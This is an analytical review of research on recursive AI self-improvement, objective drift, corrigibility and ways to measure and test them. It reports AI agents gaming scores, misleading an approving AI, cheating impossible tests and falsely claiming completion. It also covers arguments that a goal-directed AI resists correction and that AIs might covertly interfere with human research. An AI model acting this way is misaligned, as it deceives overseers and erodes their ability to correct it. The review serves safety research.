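Automated researchers can also do repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, gaming rewards, seeking power and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent studied earlier research, wrote a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from several public tests.

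The scoring made it hard for a method to succeed by improving on one test alone. Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed on each test, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that closed 40% of the distance on each of three tests scored 40%. One that closed 80%, 40% and 0% had the same ordinary average but scored zero, because the fractions were multiplied together. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

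The agents made progress on all ten faults, and the leading method for each also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their methods after testing. Still, the results show that AI can do useful repair work when people can measure the fault.

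In an experiment closer to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data to reduce all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the repaired model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. A weaker model can therefore help correct a stronger one, which counts against the idea that each generation must pass on all its faults. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised its data against the same kind of audit used for the final score, and the audit covered only the ten chosen faults.

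The agents also gamed this project, but rarely. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from a flagged attempt. In most of the 39, agents repeated runs in the hope of a lucky score, and in a few they tried to mislead the AI that approved their plans. The true number may be higher, because Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cheating, so researcher and monitor could share blind spots. If the monitor missed half the cases, the rate would be about 5%.

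Chen and colleagues think the hardest faults may be those with no test yet, either because they are new or were too minor to measure in weaker models. Some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempted repair would take far longer than the half-hour runs in this project. Alignment could then improve more slowly than ability. The researchers also did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a successor would go through.

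Direct evidence of repair across generations is scarce. Pu and colleagues cite a survey that found few studies that repaired successor systems and then let them resume improving. Such studies would be especially useful because a repair only postpones the problem if it disappears when improvement resumes.

### How the evidence of safety could be wrong

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even honest AI research agents could help convince people that a dangerous successor is safe. They assume that the agents are not scheming, that is, not strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The argument therefore applies to systems that merely make mistakes, and it is one of the better reasons to think that brittleness itself could be dangerous.

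One plan is for each generation of agents to gather the evidence that the next is safe. People can easily check some of this work, such as whether code runs, but other parts call for judgements they often get wrong, such as whether a test of honesty in a simulated office shows how a model will behave in a real laboratory. If people consistently make the same mistakes, training agents on their approval will teach the agents to make them too.

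Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training for approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they don't. AI systems also produce far more work for people to read, and may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Eventually they may use arguments that people cannot follow. Current models already misreport difficult work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. People can catch many of these cases now, because a false claim about code is easy to check.

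A safety assessment can also be wrong when every study in it is sound. Suppose a laboratory initially puts the chance that its successor model is scheming at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Ten studies each find a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds of scheming fall to about 1 to 4,100, or a 0.02% chance. But if all ten depend on one shared assumption and so amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds fall only to 1 to 8, or an 11% chance. Agents with the same weights and training data are particularly likely to share assumptions without anyone noticing.

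Scientists have often made errors of judgement and corrected them later. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that an invisible medium carried light until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on later correction, because a laboratory might discover its mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report illustrates both sides of this argument. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR judged the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. Yet METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests and the absence of public reports to the contrary since the model's release suggested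 that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field. An outside reviewer had caught the weak reasoning, and experience with the model had supplied some of the missing evidence. Gathering that experience was safe only because the model was too limited to do what people feared.

The worry may be somewhat overstated, because a laboratory can deploy a new model gradually, giving it limited work at first and extending its role while watching for small failures. Models like Sol do show smaller failures first. Gradual deployment depends on the small failures resembling the large ones. It would also give little warning if a model behaved differently once it had more power, though an accidental fault would not be deliberately hidden until then.

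Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, neither of which is ready for use. A laboratory could train agents on problems with known answers and hope that good judgement carries over to harder problems, but it can't check this unless it can already judge the harder problems. Or it could break a difficult judgement into simpler parts for people to check, but the parts are hard to recombine when, like the ten studies, they are not independent.

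### Whether a nearly correct system would correct itself

The most hopeful answer is that an AI would not need perfect goals if it wanted people to correct it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this case in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. A corrigible system helps people find its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Christiano argued that a sufficiently corrigible system would tend to become more so, because it would help people fix its remaining flaws and would want its successors to do the same. He compared this to a broad basin, where anything that starts near enough to the bottom moves towards it.

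A simple equation shows what the idea requires. Let e be the distance between a system's objectives and the intended ones, k the fraction of that distance that remains after correction, and b the new error that each generation adds:

next e = k × e + b

With e = 10, k = 0.5 and b = 2, the distance falls to 7, then 5.5, and eventually settles at 4. The errors never disappear, but they stay small, so the makers didn't have to get the first system exactly right. If nobody finds the faults, k is 1 and the distance grows by 2 in every generation. If a system is so far off that it resists correction, k can rise above 1, and the distance then grows faster each generation. Nobody knows how wide the basin is, meaning how far off a system can be before that starts to happen.

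Yudkowsky doubts that a basin of this kind would form naturally. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, because a system will do worse at almost any goal if people switch it off. In his view, developers would constantly have to work against the system's tendency to resist correction.

A brittle system's willingness to accept correction reduces k only if somebody can find the fault. Finding it may not be enough, since the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested recognised many of their errors without fixing them. Jose and Stastny's experiment with beliefs about cheating also showed that a stated attitude doesn't guarantee matching behaviour. So a system might describe itself as corrigible, and behave that way in most conversations, without reliably correcting the faults that matter in its research.

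Formal work on goal preservation asks a related question: would an ideal reasoner keep its goals when it changes itself or builds a successor? Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found an obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent acts only if it can prove, within a formal system T, that the action serves its goal. Before it builds a successor that reasons in the same way, it needs to know that whatever the successor proves in T is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb gets in the way:

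if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P

An agent using T that trusted T about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. An agent using T can safely trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor can trust only one that uses a still weaker system, so reasoning power declines with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions but no complete one.

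The result weakens the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent system would automatically know how to build a trustworthy successor, because the difficulty remains even for an agent that never makes a mistake. It does not show that real AI systems must lose their goals, since laboratories rely on tests and statistics rather than proofs, and no current model has a goal written down as a formula.

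*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Tom Everitt and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent would choose to keep its goal, which depends on how the agent judges the future. In an invented example, a research agent that currently aims for correct results considers a change that would make it slightly faster but would also make it aim for impressive results instead.

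| Kind of agent | Expected score without the change | Expected score with the change | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: judges the future by whatever goal it will have then | 70 | 100 | Adopts the easier goal |
| Ignorant: uses its current goal but doesn't foresee that the change affects it | 70 | 75 | Loses its goal by accident |
| Realistic: uses its current goal and foresees the effect | 70 | 20 | Keeps its goal |

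Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for the realistic agent. A brittle system is more likely to resemble the ignorant agent, because it may be good at finding changes that raise a score but poor at predicting how those changes will affect its successor's goals.

The ability to preserve goals could stop further drift, but it could also make an earlier mistake permanent, because a realistic agent protects whatever goal it has. If training has already given it a mistaken objective, it has a reason to prevent people from correcting that objective. Christiano's proposal avoids this only if the system's goals include accepting correction.

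### Whether an AI would refuse to build a dangerous successor

An AI with mistaken goals might decide not to improve itself at all. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable successor would threaten its maker for the same reasons that advanced AI might threaten people. A successor with different goals could take resources from the older system or replace it. Gatlen raised this possibility for one fictional AI, but Salib makes a general case.

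Training a successor with the same reward would not ensure that it shares the older AI's goal. Salib imagines an AI trained to make paper clips that has learned to value bending metal. It uses the same reward to train a more capable successor, which finds that casting metal is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but the older AI would regard it as a failure. The older AI's real goal is spread across its weights, and the AI may find it no easier to read there than people do.

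Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor to its own goals. If it can align successors before it recognises the risk, it has no need to pause. If it recognises the risk first, it should stop until it has solved alignment. Salib thinks recognising the risk is easiest and alignment hardest. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AIs, and that people would have time to solve alignment first.

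This prediction assumes that abilities arrive roughly in order of difficulty. Salib points out that most people can understand the danger, while very few can improve on the best AI systems. But that order is much less dependable in systems with uneven abilities, where success at a hard task doesn't guarantee success at an easier one. A brittle system might be able to improve its successor before it could reliably recognise the danger. Salib considers this unlikely, but says the danger would be moderate or high if it were likely.

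Today's models can explain the risk when asked, and Salib notes that GPT-4 could already do so in 2024. To hold back, a system would also have to know its own goals, notice during ordinary work that a proposed change could alter them, and care enough about the result to stop. An agent asked to speed up a training run may never connect the task with its own future. And if its goals vary from one conversation to the next, it may have no stable goals to protect.

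Salib accepts that people might use AI systems without such awareness to improve AI, and calls that a serious danger. He excludes it from his argument because he is responding to the classic picture of a rational agent that chooses to improve itself. The exclusion matters a lot in 2026, when people choose the research goals and models do much of the work. Recent acceleration at Anthropic shows that improvement can continue without an AI that chooses it, though this doesn't refute Salib's argument.

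A refusal would not necessarily be good news either. Salib suggests that capable AIs might cooperate to stop people from building better systems, possibly by interfering with human research. He thinks this could protect humanity from a dangerous superintelligence, but people would also have lost control of their research to systems whose goals they had not chosen. A refusal that people could see and overrule would be a useful warning, but hidden resistance would be one of the failures that the safety checks are supposed to catch.

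### How long it takes to find a fault

Even a fault that people can repair may spread if it takes too long to find. Suppose people take 60 days to discover that a new model has a mistaken objective. If the model takes 120 days to help build its successor, they can stop the work halfway. If each generation takes only 30 days, two more may exist by then, and people would have to trace which data, code and tests those generations had inherited.

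Anthropic has started to address this directly. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The Straits Times reports that he recommended a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic may extend its own period over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues more generally that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it.

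The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the pledge hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that a runaway process would pass through six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. The actual delay could be shorter, because an older model can keep working on the next one during the wait.

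Two weeks would be long enough for a laboratory to run several searches for known faults before its new model joined the research. Chen and colleagues' agents worked for up to 48 hours on each fault, and Sonnet 5 needed about 60 hours to repair the early version of Opus 4.8. The laboratory would be much less likely to find a fault that appears only after weeks of work, or one that nobody has yet written a test for.

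## What each argument predicts and which tests would separate them

The argument that brittleness is reassuring concerns whether the improvement loop can sustain itself, while the argument that it is alarming concerns whether objective drift accumulates from one generation to the next. A loop could do both, neither, or only one of these, so there are four possible outcomes.

### Four possible outcomes

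The reassuring argument predicts that errors will stall the self-improvement loop while objectives stay roughly as intended. If the loop instead sustains itself, and each generation is more capable than the last but further from what its makers wanted, the alarming argument is right.

A loop can also stall after harmful drift. Suppose each generation helps to build a better one until the sixth, when the remaining problems become too hard and the reproduction number falls below 1. If an objective went wrong in the fourth generation and nobody noticed, the sixth probably still has the flaw, and thousands of companies may already be using that model. The sceptics would be right that the loop would stall, but the model could do damage with the abilities it already had.

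Finally, a loop can continue with stable objectives, but only if verifiers catch mistaken objectives about as well as they catch lost ability. Progress would be fast, and the remaining dangers would come mostly from how people used very capable AI.

Suppose someone puts the chance of a self-sustaining loop at 40% and the chance of harmful drift at 30%, and treats the two as independent:

| | Objectives stay stable | Harmful drift accumulates |
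|---|---|---|
| Loop stalls | 42% | 18% |
| Loop sustains itself | 28% | 12% |

On these invented figures, loops that stall account for three-fifths of the risk of drift. The true share is probably smaller, because a loop that stalls early passes through fewer generations. If each generation has a 2.5% chance of an uncaught change in objectives, the chance of at least one is about 12% over five generations and 40% over 20. The verifier affects both whether the loop closes and whether it drifts. If a laboratory lowers its standards to keep the loop going, drift becomes more likely. Improving the checks may reduce drift and also make the loop more likely to close.

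### Predictions for the next few generations

| What to observe | If errors act as a brake | If errors pass on mistaken goals |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected work as automation grows | Takes up a rising share of effort, so each accepted gain costs more | Stays level or falls, while later audits find more faults in accepted work |
| Speed after a laboratory reduces human review | Rises briefly, then falls back as missed errors spoil experiments | Rises and stays up, because the missed faults don't harm research |
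| Misalignment from one version to the next | Shows no steady trend, or comes with lost ability | Rises on independent tests while ability also rises |
| Delay before people find faults | Stays short compared with a generation, because faults break something | Grows until successors are at work before people find the fault |

A high rejection rate alone does not show that errors are holding a loop back. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built AIDE², a system in which a research agent rewrites its own code but keeps the same language model. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if the new agent does better on results that it cannot see while it works. In an eight-day run, it accepted only seven of 99 rewrites, yet the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that people had spent two years developing. Rejected rewrites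 cost money to test but did no other harm. The reassuring argument therefore holds only if the cost of rejected work grows faster than the value of accepted work.

Speed in calendar time can also mislead. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that progress can accelerate even while each further improvement takes more work, if more work happens in parallel. A laboratory that cuts review should also speed up at first under either argument. The predictions differ a generation or two later, when the missed errors have had time to matter.

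### Why another failed agent tells us little

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents wrote two research papers that the experts rejected. AI as Normal Technology reports that both runs stopped with more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent, and that the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. A sceptic can cite the poor judgement, while someone who is alarmed can cite the fact that the agents disregarded instructions and still produced a finished paper. The result does little to separate the two arguments, because both sides expected today's agents to fail at such work.

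Under Bayes' rule, how far an observation should shift belief between the arguments depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability under one argument divided by its probability under the other. The example below uses invented probabilities to show how an observer's belief changes. For simplicity, it assumes that exactly one of the arguments is right and that the observer starts at 50% for each.

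| Observation | Chance if the reassuring argument is right | Chance if the alarming argument is right | New belief in the alarming argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent fails at open-ended research | 95% | 90% | 49% |
| An agent succeeds at it | 5% | 10% | 67% |
| A mistaken objective spreads over three generations while research scores rise | 5% | 40% | 89% |
| A careful search finds no such spread | 95% | 60% | 39% |

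The failure has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in favour of the reassuring argument, so it should barely change belief in either argument. Ten independent failures would lower belief in the alarming argument only to 37%, and ten failures by similar models would lower it less because they are not independent. The spread of a mistaken objective has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the alarming argument. Finding no spread is weaker evidence, because drift might take more than three generations or the search might miss it.

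### Measuring whether the loop sustains itself

Burtsev proposes measuring recursive gain, closure and hardening over successive development cycles. A laboratory could estimate recursive gain by giving matched teams the same research problems, computers and budget, but giving one team the newest model and the other its predecessor. For closure, it could compare the improvement small-scale tests predicted with the improvement that carried over to the full-size successor. For hardening, it could keep one old model and measure how much less it achieves with the same budget each time the state of the art advances.

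METR has tried something close to the first of these measurements. In July 2026 it proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to give better value than an agent working alone. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% improvement in the contest costs about $2,500 in human labour. After runs costing more than $10,000, it estimated the agents' horizons at between $0 and $3,000. The apparent gains of two older models disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Only about 70% of the best models' contributions seemed good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept.

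If this horizon kept rising from one model to the next, that would be evidence of growing recursive gain. But it measures only agents working alone, and most of the acceleration at Anthropic has come from agents helping people. METR also warns that an agent will find less to improve in a problem that other agents have already worked on. In a test of hardening, this could make research look harder than it would be for a system with different strengths.

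Economists have tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop from existing data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find that AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in staff or computing power only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point, three-fifths of what a self-sustaining loop needs, and they think it has been rising. Naam's estimate implied a loop at only a tenth to a fifth of the required strength. The gap between these estimates is a good reason to collect better data.

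The measurements would have to be precise as well as repeated. In Burtsev's model, a small lead near the threshold grows at a rate of about

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

where v is the speed of progress, σ the hardening rate, R the reproduction number and τ the length of a cycle. With a half-year cycle and vσ equal to 1 per year, a lead grows by about 7% a year if R is 1.1 and shrinks by about 7% if R is 0.9. Benchmark scores could not reveal so small a difference. METR's own range for the acceleration at Anthropic runs from 1.3 to 3.

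One cycle is also too few because a burst of progress can look like a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose training consists of two steps that use equal computing power, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. A tenfold improvement in that step makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, but another tenfold improvement adds only 9%.

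Srikanth and colleagues tried a more direct experiment called the ignition test. For improvement to accelerate, a discovered agent should be better at driving the loop than the agent that discovered it. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps of their run and had it direct three new runs of 50 steps each, while the human-developed agent directed three others from the same starting point. The average final scores were almost equal, at 0.780 and 0.782. The discovered agent's runs got close to their final average in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but the results varied too much between runs to show a real difference, and the researchers considered a decisive comparison too expensive.

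### Following a line of successors

To find out whether drift accumulates, a laboratory could keep every version in a line of successors and run the same tests of objectives on each one. An outside group should write the tests, and the laboratory should never let the results affect which changes it accepts. When someone invents a better test, the group should run it on the old versions too. Otherwise a rise in detected faults could mean only that the tests had improved.

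Gong and colleagues suggest evaluating the system at one moment, each accepted update, the cumulative effect of many updates, and what descendants inherit. To trace inherited faults, the laboratory would also need records of which data, code and models went into each version. As a control, it could train some successors by the same method but without material from their predecessors. A fault that appeared in both groups would probably come from the method, while one that appeared only in the ordinary successors would probably be inherited.

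The tests would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some misbehaviour from 1% to 2% at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 test cases per version. For a rise from 1% to 5%, they would need about 280.

In AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues checked how often their agents gamed a speed test for short programs that run on graphics chips, a kind of task the loop had never used for selection. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% for the one accepted at step 47 and 32% for the last. The agents' behaviour seems to have improved along with their performance, which neither argument predicts. But the whole fall amounts to about nine cases out of 38, and the researchers could not tell which rewrites caused it. One rewrite added a standing reminder that hidden data would decide the score, which may have discouraged gaming. The model's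 weights never changed, so the experiment could not show drift in objectives stored there.

### Planting faults and timing their discovery

The experiments on drift used faults that researchers already knew how to find. A small team could measure how long an unknown fault stays hidden by planting faults in an isolated copy of the development process and keeping the list secret from the reviewers. Half the faults should reduce the AI's ability, for instance by corrupting some training data. The other half should leave its scores unchanged, for instance by adding stored skills that skip a permission check.

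Suppose the team plants 20 failures of ability and 20 mistaken objectives, and a generation lasts 60 days. If reviewers find 18 of the failures and 17 of the mistaken objectives before the next generation starts work, the two kinds of fault are about equally visible, and the reassuring argument gains support. If they find 18 and 5, a successor would inherit most of the mistaken objectives, which are the faults that matter to the alarming argument. Repeating the test each generation would show whether the gap between the two kinds was widening. Faults that people invent may be easier to find than those that training produces, so the test is more likely to underestimate than overestimate how long reviewers take to find real faults.

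Two review teams can also estimate how many faults they both miss, without planting any. If one team finds 30 faults, the other finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists, then the second team has found a third of the first team's faults. If its 20 faults are also a third of all the faults, there are about 60 in total, and 20 of them are on neither list. The method works only if the teams search independently. Two copies of one AI reviewer would tend to find the same faults, which would make the estimate too low.

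### Fixed and self-revised verifiers

AIDE² could rewrite how an agent chose among its own attempts, but not the rule that decided which agent survived. Researchers could test how much this limit matters by starting several loops from the same system, keeping the verifier fixed in some and letting each version revise it for the next in the others. An outside test hidden from all the loops would measure ability and objectives.

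If scores rose steadily in the loops with revised verifiers but the outside test showed no gains, those loops would be stalling unnoticed. If ability rose but objectives got worse only in those loops, self-revision would be the likely cause of the drift. Improvement in both ability and objectives would count against both arguments. Gong and colleagues point out that a fixed verifier can also be biased, and will then favour the same mistake every round. Adding loops in which people revise the verifier would help distinguish the harm done by a bad standard from the harm done by a changing one.

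Each version of the experiment needs several runs because chance alone can make a loop go wrong. If 99 rewrites are no better than the current agent, and each has a 1% chance of scoring higher by luck, the loop has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of them. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a falsely accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for everything that follows.

Their final agent had also altered part of its own evaluation. One scoring program crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent added a small patch to stop the crashes. The patch was helpful, but an agent that can make such repairs could also change the scoring in its own favour. Experimenters would have to record every change to the scoring, even in loops whose verifier is supposed to be fixed.

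### Which data exist and which are missing

OpenAI publishes its agents' success rates by type and length of task, along with their use and cost, and argues that the law should require AI companies to report signs of recursive self-improvement. Its figures have gaps that matter for these tests. In its September analysis, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The analysis also left out tasks with uncertain results, which may include the errors that are hardest to see.

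Anthropic has let METR see more than it has published. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including its own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed from METR's November study the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge how quickly research is getting harder. McCandlish promised in ETV Bharat's report that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its speed.

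Cunningham and colleagues list what outsiders can already estimate. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for the first stage of training small models, to 10-fold for the whole process. No data exist on how much computing power companies use to run AI models for research, the input that has grown most visibly at OpenAI.

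These gaps are large enough to change the answer. In their model, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If staff account for a third of spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, while computing accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold, total effort grows about threefold a year. The return is then 1.0 if efficiency also grows threefold a year, and 2.1 if it grows tenfold. All else equal, that difference would raise a reproduction number from 0.6 to above 1.2.

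Nearly all of this information concerns whether the loop can sustain itself. Measuring drift would also require companies to publish every version's results on the same tests of its objectives, how long each serious fault went undiscovered, and the share of accepted work that they later withdrew. They could release most of this without revealing how their models work.

### Acting before the results are in

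Even with good measurements of the loop, people might not know what to expect from it. Conitzer argued in November 2026 that nobody has a clear framework for predicting the outcome of recursive self-improvement. At an AI safety event in October, he joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which starting it would make sense. These ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

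Conitzer thinks the conditions differed so much because people had different outcomes in mind. The process might fizzle out. If it took off, it might produce a much stronger version of today's AI that still worked mainly through computers, one that ran factories and robots in ways people could follow, or an AI that understood the world in terms people could not grasp. He knows of nobody who has worked out which outcome is likely or what that depends on. He concludes that people cannot claim the process is safe while they do not understand its risks. This is a weaker claim than saying the process is dangerous, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to start it.

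He also analyses the choice as a game between two parties. A party that starts a process gains 1, and each process does expected damage r to both parties. If r is 1/4, both gain by starting. If r is 3/4, each does better by starting whatever the other does, but if both start, each loses 1/2, so both would be better off if neither started. If r is 3/2, starting harms even the party that does it, so neither should start.

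The case for waiting follows from the same numbers. Suppose a party with no rival thinks r is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/2. The expected value of starting at once is 1/8 of the benefit. If the party first runs a test that reveals r, and starts only if r is 1/4, the expected value rises to 3/8 of the benefit. The test is therefore worth running if the loss from delay is less than a quarter of the benefit. No real test would be so reliable, and r would be hard to express as one number.

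A rival can change this. Conitzer considers the case where two processes are no more dangerous than one, because either all are disastrous or none are. If one party is going to start anyway, the other avoids no damage by waiting and gives up the benefit. But when r is above 1, neither gains by starting alone if the other holds back. A test that revealed a high r would therefore lead either party to stop only if each also had reason to believe the other would stop.

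Laboratories that wait must also decide how to use their computers. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The next week, the computing power devoted to trial-and-error training of Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other work that researchers moved onto the free machines offset about 85% of the drop. A pause on one model may therefore do little to slow the laboratory as a whole. Some of the spare capacity could go to repeated tests like the one that Srikanth and colleagues could not afford.
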